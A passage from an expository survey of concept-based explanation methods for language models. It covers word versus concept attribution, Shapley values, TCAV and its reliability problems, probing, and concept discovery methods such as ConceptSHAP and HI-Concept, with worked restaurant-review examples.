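# Concept-based explanations of language models and the people who supply the concepts

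## Words and concepts as units of explanation

A concept-based explanation of a language model accounts for an output in terms of ideas that a person can recognise in the text, such as "poor service" in a restaurant review or "work experience" in a job application. A concept is roughly an idea more general than any one word, though researchers disagree about the details. Older methods give each word a score for how much it affected the output. Both approaches apply to text classifiers, which put texts into categories or rate them, and to text generators such as chatbots. People do much of the work of choosing, naming and checking the concepts.

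### One review, two explanations

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of restaurant reviews for testing explanations. Each review has labels for four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept is positive, negative or, if the text does not mention it, unknown. In the toy example "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," food and ambiance are positive, service is negative, noise is unknown, and the overall rating is four stars out of five. The real reviews are longer. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 of them and had crowdworkers write edited versions, for a total of 15,089 texts. Five people labeled each text.

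Suppose a classifier predicts 3.6 stars for the lobster review and 3.0 stars for a text with no information about the restaurant. An explanation then has to account for the 0.6-star difference. The table gives made-up examples of a word attribution and a concept attribution, with scores in stars.

| Word | Score | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | +1.0 | food | +0.8 |
| lobster | +0.2 | ambiance | +0.5 |
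| and | +0.1 | service | −0.8 |
| decor | +0.3 | noise | 0.0 |
| but | −0.2 | residual | +0.1 |
| rude | −0.7 | | |
| waiter | −0.1 | | |

Both sets of scores add up to 0.6. The residual is the part of the output that no concept on the list accounts for. "Excellent" applies to both the lobster and the decor, so a reader can't divide its single score between food and ambiance. The complaint about service, by contrast, is spread over two words, or three if the reader counts "but".

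The explanations in the table are local, meaning that each concerns one text. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole body of texts, such as how much bad service lowers the predicted rating on average. Which kind is useful depends on who is asking. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, give the example of a physician, who needs a local explanation of the prediction for one patient, and a scientist, who benefits more from a global one.

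### Where word scores fall short

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of computational stages called layers. At each layer, the model represents the text as hidden states, which are lists of numbers, usually one list per token. It uses the last layer's hidden states to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible output, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A classifier may have one logit per star rating, while a generator has one for every token in its vocabulary.

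One way to score a word is to take the gradient, the rate at which a logit changes when the numbers standing for that word change by a tiny amount. Another is to take the word out and run the model again. If $\ell_y(x)$ is the logit for output $y$ on text $x$, the score of word $i$ is then

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i" replaced by something that stands for its absence.

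Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report from the developer Guide Labs, that neither gradients nor word removal is a safe way to measure a word's effect in a model with ordinary training. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, but people usually want to know what would happen without the word, and the two agree only where the model is close to linear. Removing the word leaves a gap or a placeholder in the text. If the model wasn't trained on such texts, part of the measured change is its reaction to odd input.

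Calculating importance scores more accurately would not remove the difficulties that come from using words as the unit. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, studied what happens when one idea spans several words, as in "New York". They showed 100 crowdworkers sentences from Wikipedia in which the strength of a colour marked each word's importance to a fact-checking model, and asked them to rate a given word's importance from 1 to 7. The colours were random for 64 of the participants, but a word's neighbours still affected its rating. Participants tended to rate a word higher when it formed a phrase with a strongly coloured word to its left, and lower when the strongly coloured neighbour was outside the phrase. The other 36 participants saw real scores, and neighbours affected their ratings too, though in a different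 pattern. Jacovi and colleagues tested only English text, lay readers and colour-coding, and they offer the result as proof that the effect exists. It means that correct scores can give a reader a wrong impression. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) had already reported similar distortions from word length, sentence length and repeated exposure, and presented corrections for some of them.

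Function words are another problem because every token gets a score, including "and" in the table. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) compared scores by part of speech for three models and found that function words have a lower median and a narrower range than content words, but still receive some of the total score. Some researchers therefore leave such tokens out. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) skips punctuation and formatting marks, and *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) lets users ignore stop words (very common words such as "the"). This shortens the list, but it requires deciding in advance which words cannot matter, and a common word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a review.

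Word scores are harder to interpret when the text is long. A 600-word job application gives 600 scores or more. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, note that laypeople find word-score maps hard to interpret, especially when there are many features. Calderon and Reichart point out that this is less of a problem for images, because a highlighted region makes sense at a glance. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* handles long inputs by scoring paragraphs first, then sentences, phrases and words. This shortens the list, but a single paragraph may contain several concepts, such as when a paragraph about the waiter also mentions the soup.

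Text generators add another problem, because each word they write becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose that a chatbot answers the lobster review with an apology. A method that explains the tenth word of the reply may give most of the credit to the ninth. That is a reasonable account of what drove the tenth word, but it doesn't show what in the review led to the apology. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls confusing these two questions the self-attribution fallacy and argues that a word score has no fixed meaning until someone states which question it answers. One way to state it is to explain the probability of the whole reply and score only the words of the prompt, as *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* does.

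### What a coarser unit gains and risks

Some of the best-known evidence that people do better with concepts comes from images. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a study in which 50 participants were shown explanations of two classifiers of captioned images, one that relied on the caption and one that relied on the object shown. Given maps of important pixels, 52% of participants could work out which classifier relied on what, about what guessing would produce. Given scores for the concepts, they were almost always right. The comparison somewhat favors concepts, since the scores were for the caption and the object, which were what participants were asked about. Someone who did not already suspect that a classifier relied on the caption would have had no reason to include it among the concepts to be scored.

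*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) argues that more abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less well. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what affects the model's output, and plausibility is the degree to which it seems reasonable to people. For example, it is highly plausible that a classifier took a star off a restaurant review because the review described a rude waiter, but this explanation would be unfaithful if the classifier had marked the review down for being short.

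Feldhus and colleagues found this gap when they turned word scores into sentences. People rated the sentences written by the language model GPT-3.5 highest by far, but those sentences did not reproduce the scores faithfully. Filled-in templates were faithful by design but less helpful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. Concepts carry more of this risk than single words, because an explanation in terms of food and service sounds sensible whether or not the model uses anything like those concepts.

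### What counts as a concept

The literature has no agreed definition of "concept". *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) counts single content words as concepts, so "lobster" and "rude" would each be one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) uses whole sentences, on the grounds that tokens are noisy and ambiguous while a sentence expresses a complete thought. The lobster review would then be one concept, with a single score for both its praise and its complaint. Both definitions are choices about how to divide the input, and neither fits the idea of a concept as something more general than a word that can appear in many different wordings.

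Other definitions start from what texts are about. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) treats concepts as attributes that people define, such as a job applicant's gender or professional experience, which a text can convey without naming. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) treats a concept as a hidden variable, such as tense, sentiment or topic, that has a limited set of values and helped shape the text. The four restaurant concepts fit both descriptions. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) uses a broader definition, which includes any pattern that a model has learned and a person can describe, from words that start with "anti-" to the names of capital cities.

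A third group looks inside the model. Yeh and colleagues loosely define a concept as a vector that represents the hidden states of the texts or images in which the concept occurs, which makes it a direction in the space of hidden states. In their survey of the field across images and text, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) also count clusters of similar examples and typical training examples as concepts. Shani (2026) points out in *From Found to Designed* that cognitive scientists use "concept" differently, for a mental representation that lets people categorise things and that stays stable across encounters and between people. Shani holds that the features researchers recover from language models fall well short of that.

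Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs define a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a description for people. This definition is useful because it covers both the model and the person. The variable, such as a direction in the model's hidden states, contributes to the output, and someone can change it to alter the model's behaviour. The description consists of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and some characteristic words. For "poor service", the description might list "rude", "slow" and "ignored", and turning the variable down should raise the predicted rating of the lobster review.

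Much of the disagreement seems milder given that many authors define only one half of the pair, either the description or the variable. Toker and colleagues start from descriptions and measure from outside how the concepts affect a model, without claiming that any particular variable stands for "gender". A direction that a computer finds in the hidden states is a variable that has no description yet. A description and its variable can also fail to match. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs imagine a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its score could correctly predict what happens when someone changes the variable, but the label would still mislead readers. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, suggests testing the match by checking whether people can predict from a text how active each concept is, and from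 the active concepts what the model's output will be.

A post-hoc explanation looks for the variable in a model that was trained without regard to explanation, while a built-in explanation relies on a model designed to compute with concepts from the start, such as Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. The 2021 survey by Madsen and colleagues lists two practical advantages of post-hoc explanations, which are that they don't affect the model's performance and that they can still be produced after something has gone wrong, for instance for a court case. Guide Labs objects that ordinary training does nothing to make a model's variables match human ideas, so a search may find something that looks like a concept but plays no part in the output.

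### Dividing an output among concepts

Once there is a list of concepts, a method still has to divide the output among them. This is harder than it sounds, because the effect of one concept can depend on which others are present. Many methods borrow a solution from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the concepts in the group $S$ are present. The Shapley value of a concept is the average amount by which the output rises when that concept joins the others, taken over every order in which the concepts could join. For $n$ concepts in a set $N$, the value of concept $i$ is

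$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The lobster review includes the concepts food (a) and ambiance (b). In a made-up example, a classifier's score for "positive review" is 0.2 with neither concept present, 0.6 with food alone, 0.3 with ambiance alone and 1.0 with both.

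| Order of joining | Food adds | Ambiance adds |
|---|---|---|
| food, then ambiance | 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| ambiance, then food | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two values, 0.55 and 0.25, add up to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.2 to 1.0. On their own, food and ambiance add 0.4 and 0.1. The other 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. The equal split comes from the rule of averaging over all orders, not from the model. A reader who sees only the two values cannot tell that the concepts reinforce each other.

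The same calculation works for words, but the number of groups doubles with each extra unit. Two concepts need four runs of the model, four concepts need 16, and the seven words of the lobster review need 128. For longer lists, methods estimate the average from a sample of groups. Concepts need fewer runs because there are fewer of them, but they are harder to remove. Deleting the word "lobster" is easier than producing the same review with no opinion about the food. The Shapley values are calculated from $v$, so they will be distorted if the texts that stand for "food absent" are unnatural or also differ in other ways.

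The formula also takes the list of concepts as given. If the list had contained only food and noise, the praise for the decor would have ended up in the residual or in the wrong concept's score. Calderon and Reichart add that scores become an explanation only after someone has selected what matters and presented it in terms the audience understands. A concept-based explanation therefore raises the questions of where its concepts come from, how a method attributes the output to them, and what people contribute, from listing the first concepts to correcting wrong ones.

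## Testing concepts that people define with examples

People can define a concept by giving examples of it. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier reacts to poor service can collect reviews that complain about it instead of writing a definition. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to build a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They developed it for image classifiers, where a typical question is whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". It works on a trained model without retraining.

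### From examples to a score

A person first collects texts that show the concept and texts that do not. The second set is often a random sample. The analyst runs the model on both sets and records its hidden states at one layer. Each token has its own hidden state, so the analyst needs one to represent the whole text, such as the state of the marker token that some models place at the start. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups with a flat boundary. The concept vector $v_C$ is the direction perpendicular to that boundary (its normal), pointing towards the concept examples.

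The next step measures how the model reacts to a small push in that direction. Let $a(x)$ be the hidden state of text $x$ at the chosen layer, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the model, which turns the hidden state into a logit for class $k$. The sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on this text is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_k(a(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

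It is positive if moving the hidden state slightly towards the concept examples raises the logit. The TCAV score is the share of texts with positive sensitivity among all texts $X_k$ that belong to the class:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every text towards the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

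In this made-up example, a hidden state has only two numbers. Random reviews have an average hidden state of (1, 1), reviews that complain about service have an average of (4, 5), and both groups spread out evenly around their averages. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the concept vector of length one is (0.6, 0.8). The logit for "negative review" is $h(a_1, a_2) = a_1a_2 - 2a_2$, so its gradient is $(a_2,\ a_1 - 2)$. The table gives the sensitivity of four negative reviews.

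| Review | Hidden state | Gradient | Sensitivity to poor service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| C | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | 1.2 + 0 = 1.2 |
| D | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Any two sets of texts produce a vector, even random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the concept vector many times, typically 500, against different random examples, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Another common test compares the scores with those of "concepts" made of random examples. Kim and colleagues found that the t-test removed some spurious results, such as a high score for dots in the class "zebra". But the repeated runs change only the random examples and keep the person's own, so the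 test can't detect when the person's examples represent something other than the intended concept.

### What the method found in abusive-language classifiers

A group at the National Research Council Canada produced some of the most detailed applications to text. The researchers studied classifiers that flag abusive posts and supplied the examples themselves.

In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) tested whether classifiers trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic could recognise the anti-Asian abuse that accompanied the pandemic. They trained one classifier on Wikipedia comments and another on tweets. F1 combines how much of the abuse a classifier catches with how often it is right when it flags a text, and a perfect score is 1. On a set of pandemic tweets where 85% of the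 abuse was explicit (openly rude or insulting), the two classifiers had F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.65. On another set, where only 8% of the abuse was explicit, they scored 0.27 and 0.29.

The researchers then hand-picked 100 tweets for each of six concepts. For explicit anti-Asian abuse, the TCAV scores of the two classifiers were 0.96 and 0.92. For implicit abuse from the second set, such as a tweet whose author insisted on the name "wuhanvirus", both scores were 0.00. A classifier trained on pandemic tweets scored 0.90 for the explicit concept and 0.87 for the implicit one. A hundred examples per concept were enough to show that the two older classifiers missed abuse that doesn't use abusive words.

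Nejadgholi and colleagues also used the method to choose new training data. They added each candidate tweet to the examples of explicit abuse and recalculated the TCAV score, expecting an implicit tweet to lower it. Adding the 3,000 tweets with the lowest scores to the Wikipedia training data raised F1 on the mostly implicit set from 0.27 to 0.61, with no loss on Wikipedia comments. Adding the 4,000 tweets the classifier was least confident about raised F1 on that mostly implicit set only to 0.54, and adding all 16,000 available tweets raised it to 0.58.

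*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) generated its examples from a lexicon in which people had rated words from negative to positive. The researchers picked 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment and put them into the sentence "They are ___." For the label "insult", a toxicity classifier had TCAV scores of 0.92 for very negative adjectives, 0.77 for negative ones and 0 for the other three levels, as one would hope.

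The pattern did not hold when the sentence named a group of people. With Muslims, Black people or gay people as the subject, the classifier's sensitivity stayed high even for positive adjectives, so praise for these groups made a text look more toxic to the classifier. With disabled people as the subject, even very negative adjectives had no effect. The classifier's training had already included a bias correction based on comparing its outputs across groups, but this had evidently not removed the problem.

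A classifier can also give too much weight to a relevant concept. Negative emotion words about a minority are a good sign of abuse, but they also occur in sentences that object to abuse, such as "You have to stop calling them disgusting." *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023) compared three classifiers on 280 sentences with such words, half hateful and half condemning hate. Averaged over all possible thresholds for flagging a text, the TweetEval classifier's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. The Jigsaw and Civil Comments classifiers reached 60% and 59%.

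The ordinary TCAV score could not tell TweetEval from Jigsaw, since both scored 1.0. It counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so the researchers added a score for size:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{\mathrm{mag}} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X,\ S_{C,k}(x) > 0} S_{C,k}(x).$$

This score was 0.15 for TweetEval, 0.04 for Jigsaw and 0.05 for Civil Comments, so it correctly identified TweetEval as the worst classifier without any labelled test sentences. It did less well on single emotions aimed at groups such as teachers or neighbours. For anger, Civil Comments and TweetEval had almost the same average accuracy on the test sentences (65% and 64%), but their size scores were 0.02 and 0.17. Nejadgholi and colleagues think the two methods agree and advise using the scores only to compare classifiers, but the result for anger suggests that even these comparisons can be misleading.

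### How the examples, the layer and related concepts affect the result

A concept vector separates one set of texts from another, so its meaning depends on both sets. A vector that separates complaints about service from praise for service should represent the quality of the service. One that separates the same complaints from reviews that never mention the staff may only represent service as a topic. Kim and colleagues deliberately use this dependence in relative concept vectors, which separate two related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that the choice of contrast also mattered for photographs of skin lesions. Their linear classifiers were only 50–65% accurate at telling images with a medical concept from random images, but 60–75% accurate when the contrast was images that experts had labelled as lacking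 the concept.

In the pandemic study, the choice of random tweets affected the results so much that Nejadgholi and colleagues could not reproduce them. They replaced the linear classifier with a simple average, using the mean hidden state of the concept examples as the concept vector. This makes the vector more stable, but the average also includes whatever all tweets have in common, which may be why sets of random tweets had TCAV scores of 0.00. A direction with no consistent effect should score about 0.5, so a score of zero in that study doesn't mean that a concept is neutral.

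In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the concept vector shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their experiments matched this result, including those on two text models with concepts defined by hand-picked adjectives. But the TCAV score often remained unstable however large $N$ was.

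For example, if a different random sample turned the concept vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity of review B in the table would change from −0.2 to +0.2. The TCAV score would rise from 0.75 to 1, although no other review had changed sign. Texts whose true sensitivity is near zero can keep changing sign however precise the vector becomes. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the scores of several runs, each with a modest number of random examples.

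Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue in *α-TCAV* against dividing the examples this way, because each run then has fewer of them and produces a noisier vector. They use all the examples for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with the average of $\Phi(\alpha S_{C,k}(x))$. The function $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, while $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. A text such as B then scores roughly 0.5. Assuming normally distributed data, they show that a suitable $\alpha$ gives the same average result as the multi-run method with no more variance. Their recommendation is compatible with the earlier one because it applies to a modified score rather than the original.

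TCAV results can also depend on which layer an analyst tests. Nicolson and colleagues generated simple images of coloured and textured shapes, so that they knew which concepts determined each class. A linear classifier could detect crosses with more than 93% accuracy at every layer they tested. But for one class, the TCAV scores suggested that crosses had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The researchers also measured agreement across layers for each pair of a concept and a class, on a scale from 0 (evenly split) to 1 (unanimous). The average was 0.84, but 23% of the values were 0.5 or lower. An analyst who tests a single layer would not notice such a conflict, so the researchers recommend testing several.

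Concepts that occur together are harder to deal with. In one version of the images, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier on this version and computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. "Red" still had a high score. The classifier made no mistakes on the 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it was probably not relying on colour. The score was high because the vector for "red" also partly represented "triangle".

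The same error can occur with restaurant reviews. If restaurants are noisy on the evenings when the waiters are overworked, many examples of noise will also contain complaints about service, and a classifier that relies only on comments about service may appear to rely on comments about noise. Nicolson and colleagues suggest checking whether the vectors of related concepts point in similar directions. Sentences generated from a template avoid the problem because everything except the concept stays the same, but the result may then apply only to that kind of sentence.

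### Information that is present and information that is used

The linear classifier that produces a concept vector can also test whether a model's hidden states contain a certain piece of information. Researchers call a classifier used this way a probe. Its accuracy on new texts shows how easily the information can be read from the hidden states. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, point out that the probe is trained separately from the model, so it may rely on features that the model never uses. For example, a probe might be able to tell from a rating classifier's hidden states whether a review is about lunch or dinner, even if the meal makes no difference to the rating.

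*Before the Choice* (2026) traces the experimental case for this distinction to Ravichander and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that probes can be highly accurate for properties a model doesn't need for its task. More recent experiments use probes on cases where the model answers incorrectly. If a probe can still find the right answer in the hidden states, the information was there but did not determine the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that found the right answer in 73.9% of such errors, 37 times as often as chance.

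*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found something similar when language models had to count the letters in a word. Probes could read the counts with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, and the paper concludes that the models fail to use what they represent. However, accuracy fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Some of the information seems to have been lost before it reached that position, so the models' failure to use it doesn't fully explain their errors.

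Another weakness of probes is that they can learn to do part of the task themselves. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered the correct result of a calculation with more than 90% accuracy, even when the model's own answer was wrong. The probes could also read the input numbers almost perfectly, so in principle they could have calculated the answer from those. According to the paper, it is more likely that they sharpened a partial, noisy result already in the hidden states. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists as a standing criticism of probing that it can mix what the probe learns with what the model encodes.

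*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) tested whether models represent which words a speaker stressed. In the audio model Qwen2-Audio, a probe on the hidden states of the language-model part was 76.5% accurate, but the version trained to follow instructions was only 39.2% accurate when asked about the same recordings. This is evidence that asking a model is a poor way to find out what it represents. A model may still use information it fails to report, and this result doesn't show whether the information about emphasis affects other outputs.

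### How much a derivative can show

TCAV responds to the objection that a model may not use the information a probe can read from it. A probe depends only on the hidden states, but the derivative also depends on what the rest of the model does with them. If the rest of the model doesn't use a direction at all, the derivative along it is zero, however accurate the probe.

Kim and colleagues tested this with the same kind of captioned images they used to compare concept scores with pixel maps. They trained four networks, varying how often the captions were wrong, then measured accuracy on images without captions, where a network that had relied on the text would do worse. For taxis, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, how much they relied on the picture or the caption depended on the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. The experiment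 supports the reply, though only for two concepts that are easy to separate.

One limit, shared with word gradients, is that a derivative describes only a very small change. In the made-up example, review B has a logit of −1 and a sensitivity of −0.2, so a small step towards poor service lowers the logit slightly. But moving B all the way to the average poor-service review, from (1, 1) to (4, 5), raises the logit to 10. The sign of the derivative is therefore wrong for the larger change, which is the one a restaurant owner would ask about.

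The study of sentiment included a partial check on this. The researchers added their template sentences to random tweets and recorded how much the predicted probability of toxicity rose. It rose by an average of 0.22 for very negative sentences, 0.12 for negative ones and no more than 0.01 for the others. The TCAV scores followed the same order. But when the researchers combined very negative and very positive sentences into one concept, the probability still rose by 0.11, while the TCAV score was only 0.01. Nejadgholi and colleagues interpret the low score as correct, because the classifier hasn't learned the mixture as one concept. The result also means that a score near zero doesn't rule out a real effect on the output.

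The derivative doesn't solve the problem of related concepts either. It shows that the model responds to a direction, but the name of that direction still comes from the person's examples. In the experiment with red triangles, the model responded to the vector labelled "red", presumably because the vector also partly represented triangles.

Sensitivity also differs from contribution. The lobster review contains nothing about noise, but a classifier could still be highly sensitive to noise on that review, because the derivative measures how the output would change if the hidden state moved. TCAV scores for food, service, ambiance and noise would not add up to the 0.6 stars to be explained, and there is no residual to show how much is missing. Yeh and colleagues note that several concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one is not on the list.

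Changing a concept and observing the output gives stronger evidence that a model uses it. Researchers can remove the concept's information from the hidden states to test whether the model needs it, though Nejadgholi and colleagues mention concerns that removal has unintended side effects. Researchers can also edit the text itself, and with collections of edited reviews such as CEBaB, they can compare TCAV-based scores with the effect of a real edit. Both approaches start from concepts that someone thought to test, whereas other methods search a model's hidden states for concepts without using any examples.

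## Finding concepts in a model's hidden states

An analyst without a list of concepts can collect a model's hidden states for many texts, use an algorithm to find directions or groups in them that could be concepts, and then work out what each one stands for. The algorithms differ mainly in their criteria for a good set of candidates.

### Concepts that preserve the model's predictions

TCAV scores don't show how much a set of concepts leaves unexplained. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains a set of concept vectors that together are enough to reproduce the model's predictions. Later papers call the method ConceptSHAP, after the score it uses to measure each concept's importance.

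The analyst picks a layer and a number of concepts, and cuts each text into parts, such as runs of ten words. Let $a(x_t)$ be the hidden state of part $t$ and $v_j$ the vector of concept $j$. The concept score is

$$s_j(x_t) = \begin{cases} a(x_t)\cdot v_j & \text{if } a(x_t)\cdot v_j \ge \beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A product below the threshold $\beta$ only means that the part isn't close to the concept, so the method ignores its size. A small network $g$ then turns the concept scores back into hidden states, and the rest of the original model, $h$, computes its output from those. The completeness of the set is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that survives this detour:

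$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{chance}}},$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model is 90% accurate, guessing is 50% accurate, and the model is 82% accurate when it works from concept scores alone. Completeness is then (0.82 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.8. Only $g$ is new in this calculation. A fresh classifier trained on the concept scores might also reach 82%, but it could do so in a way that has nothing to do with the model.

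Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them, along with $g$, so that the model gives high probability to the correct labels. Two further terms in the training objective are meant to make the vectors easier for people to interpret. One pulls each vector towards the text parts already closest to it, so that its best examples resemble each other, and the other pushes the vectors apart. In a test on artificial images, where five shapes determined the labels, participants looked at the images closest to each concept and named the shape those images shared. They identified all five shapes with this method, and fewer than four on average with ordinary clustering.

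Completeness is a property of a whole set of concepts, so dividing it among individual concepts requires care. If a model's answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features is present, someone who knows all the features but one can only guess the answer. The completeness of that set is therefore 0, and adding the last feature raises it to 1. Yeh and colleagues divide completeness using the Shapley formula, with the completeness of a group of concepts in place of the model's output. In this example, every feature gets an equal share.

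Yeh and colleagues tried the method on a film-review classifier with 90% accuracy and found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. Frequent words were "worst" and "awful" for the first concept, "not" and "too" for the second, "love" and "good" for the third, and "excellent" and "perfectly" for the fourth. The importance scores were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. (These add up to 0.90, although by the formula they should add up to 0.97.) They then added five typical phrases for one concept to the end of every test review. The average predicted score fell from 0.516 to 0.103 for the first concept but only to 0.364 for the second, even though the second has the higher importance. They suspect that the second concept helps with mildly negative reviews that the first one misses. Importance here measures how much a concept helps recover accuracy over a whole data set, so ranking the two negative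 concepts by importance gives the wrong order for the size of their effects.

High completeness is also easy to reach when there are only two classes. A single direction that meant "this review is positive" would recover nearly all the predictions, but a restaurant owner would learn nothing from it about the food or the service.

### Concepts whose removal changes the output

A set of concepts can also recover the model's predictions even if removing almost any one of them makes little difference. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, compare this to ice cream and sunburn. Hot weather increases both, so ice cream sales predict sunburn without causing it. A search for predictive directions can likewise return something the model doesn't use, such as review length if reviews that praise the food tend to be long.

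Their method, HI-Concept, keeps the structure of ConceptSHAP and changes the training objective. As before, the concept scores have to reproduce the model's outputs, and the vectors have to stay close to real examples and apart from each other. A new term requires $g$ to rebuild the hidden state itself. Another rewards impact, which for concept $j$ is the average change in the output when its score becomes zero:

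$$I_j = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \bigl|\,h(g(s(x))) - h(g(s(x)\text{ with } s_j = 0))\,\bigr|.$$

The table compares the two methods on BERT and T5, pretrained language models that the researchers adapted to classify film reviews and news articles. Each method found ten concepts.

| Classifier | Average impact, ConceptSHAP | Average impact, HI-Concept | Predictions recovered, ConceptSHAP | Predictions recovered, HI-Concept |
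|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 0.050 | 0.104 | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| BERT, news | 0.025 | 0.058 | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| T5, film reviews | 0.000 | 0.094 | 60.2% | 99.5% |
| T5, news | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.0% | 99.5% |

The impact term seems to account for much of the gain. Without it, HI-Concept's average impact on the BERT news classifier fell from 0.058 to 0.029, while the share of predictions recovered stayed at 99.9%. The researchers also ran principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, on a smaller news classifier. Ten directions recovered 99.99% of its predictions with an average impact of 0.000, which supports the claim that recovery can be high even when impact is low.

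The comparison favors HI-Concept, because it is trained to increase the measure on which it is then scored. The training term always rewards a larger impact, even for a concept that the model uses only slightly and that should therefore have a small one. In the human study, four annotators marked the words that they thought had caused the predicted label in 100 news articles. HI-Concept gave those words an average score of 0.83, against 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. This shows that HI-Concept's explanations match what people expect, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness. Zhao and colleagues advise against accepting the concepts as ground truth.

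### Factoring hidden states and grouping words

Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, find concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation. They arrange the last layer's hidden states in a table $A$ with one row per excerpt and look for two smaller tables, without negative numbers, whose product is close to it:

$$A \approx UW.$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept an excerpt contains. For example, if the concept vectors are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), an excerpt with the hidden state (2, 1.5, 1.5) contains 1 unit of the first concept and 0.5 of the second. Since no number is negative, concepts never cancel each other out, which makes it easier to read an excerpt as a sum of parts.

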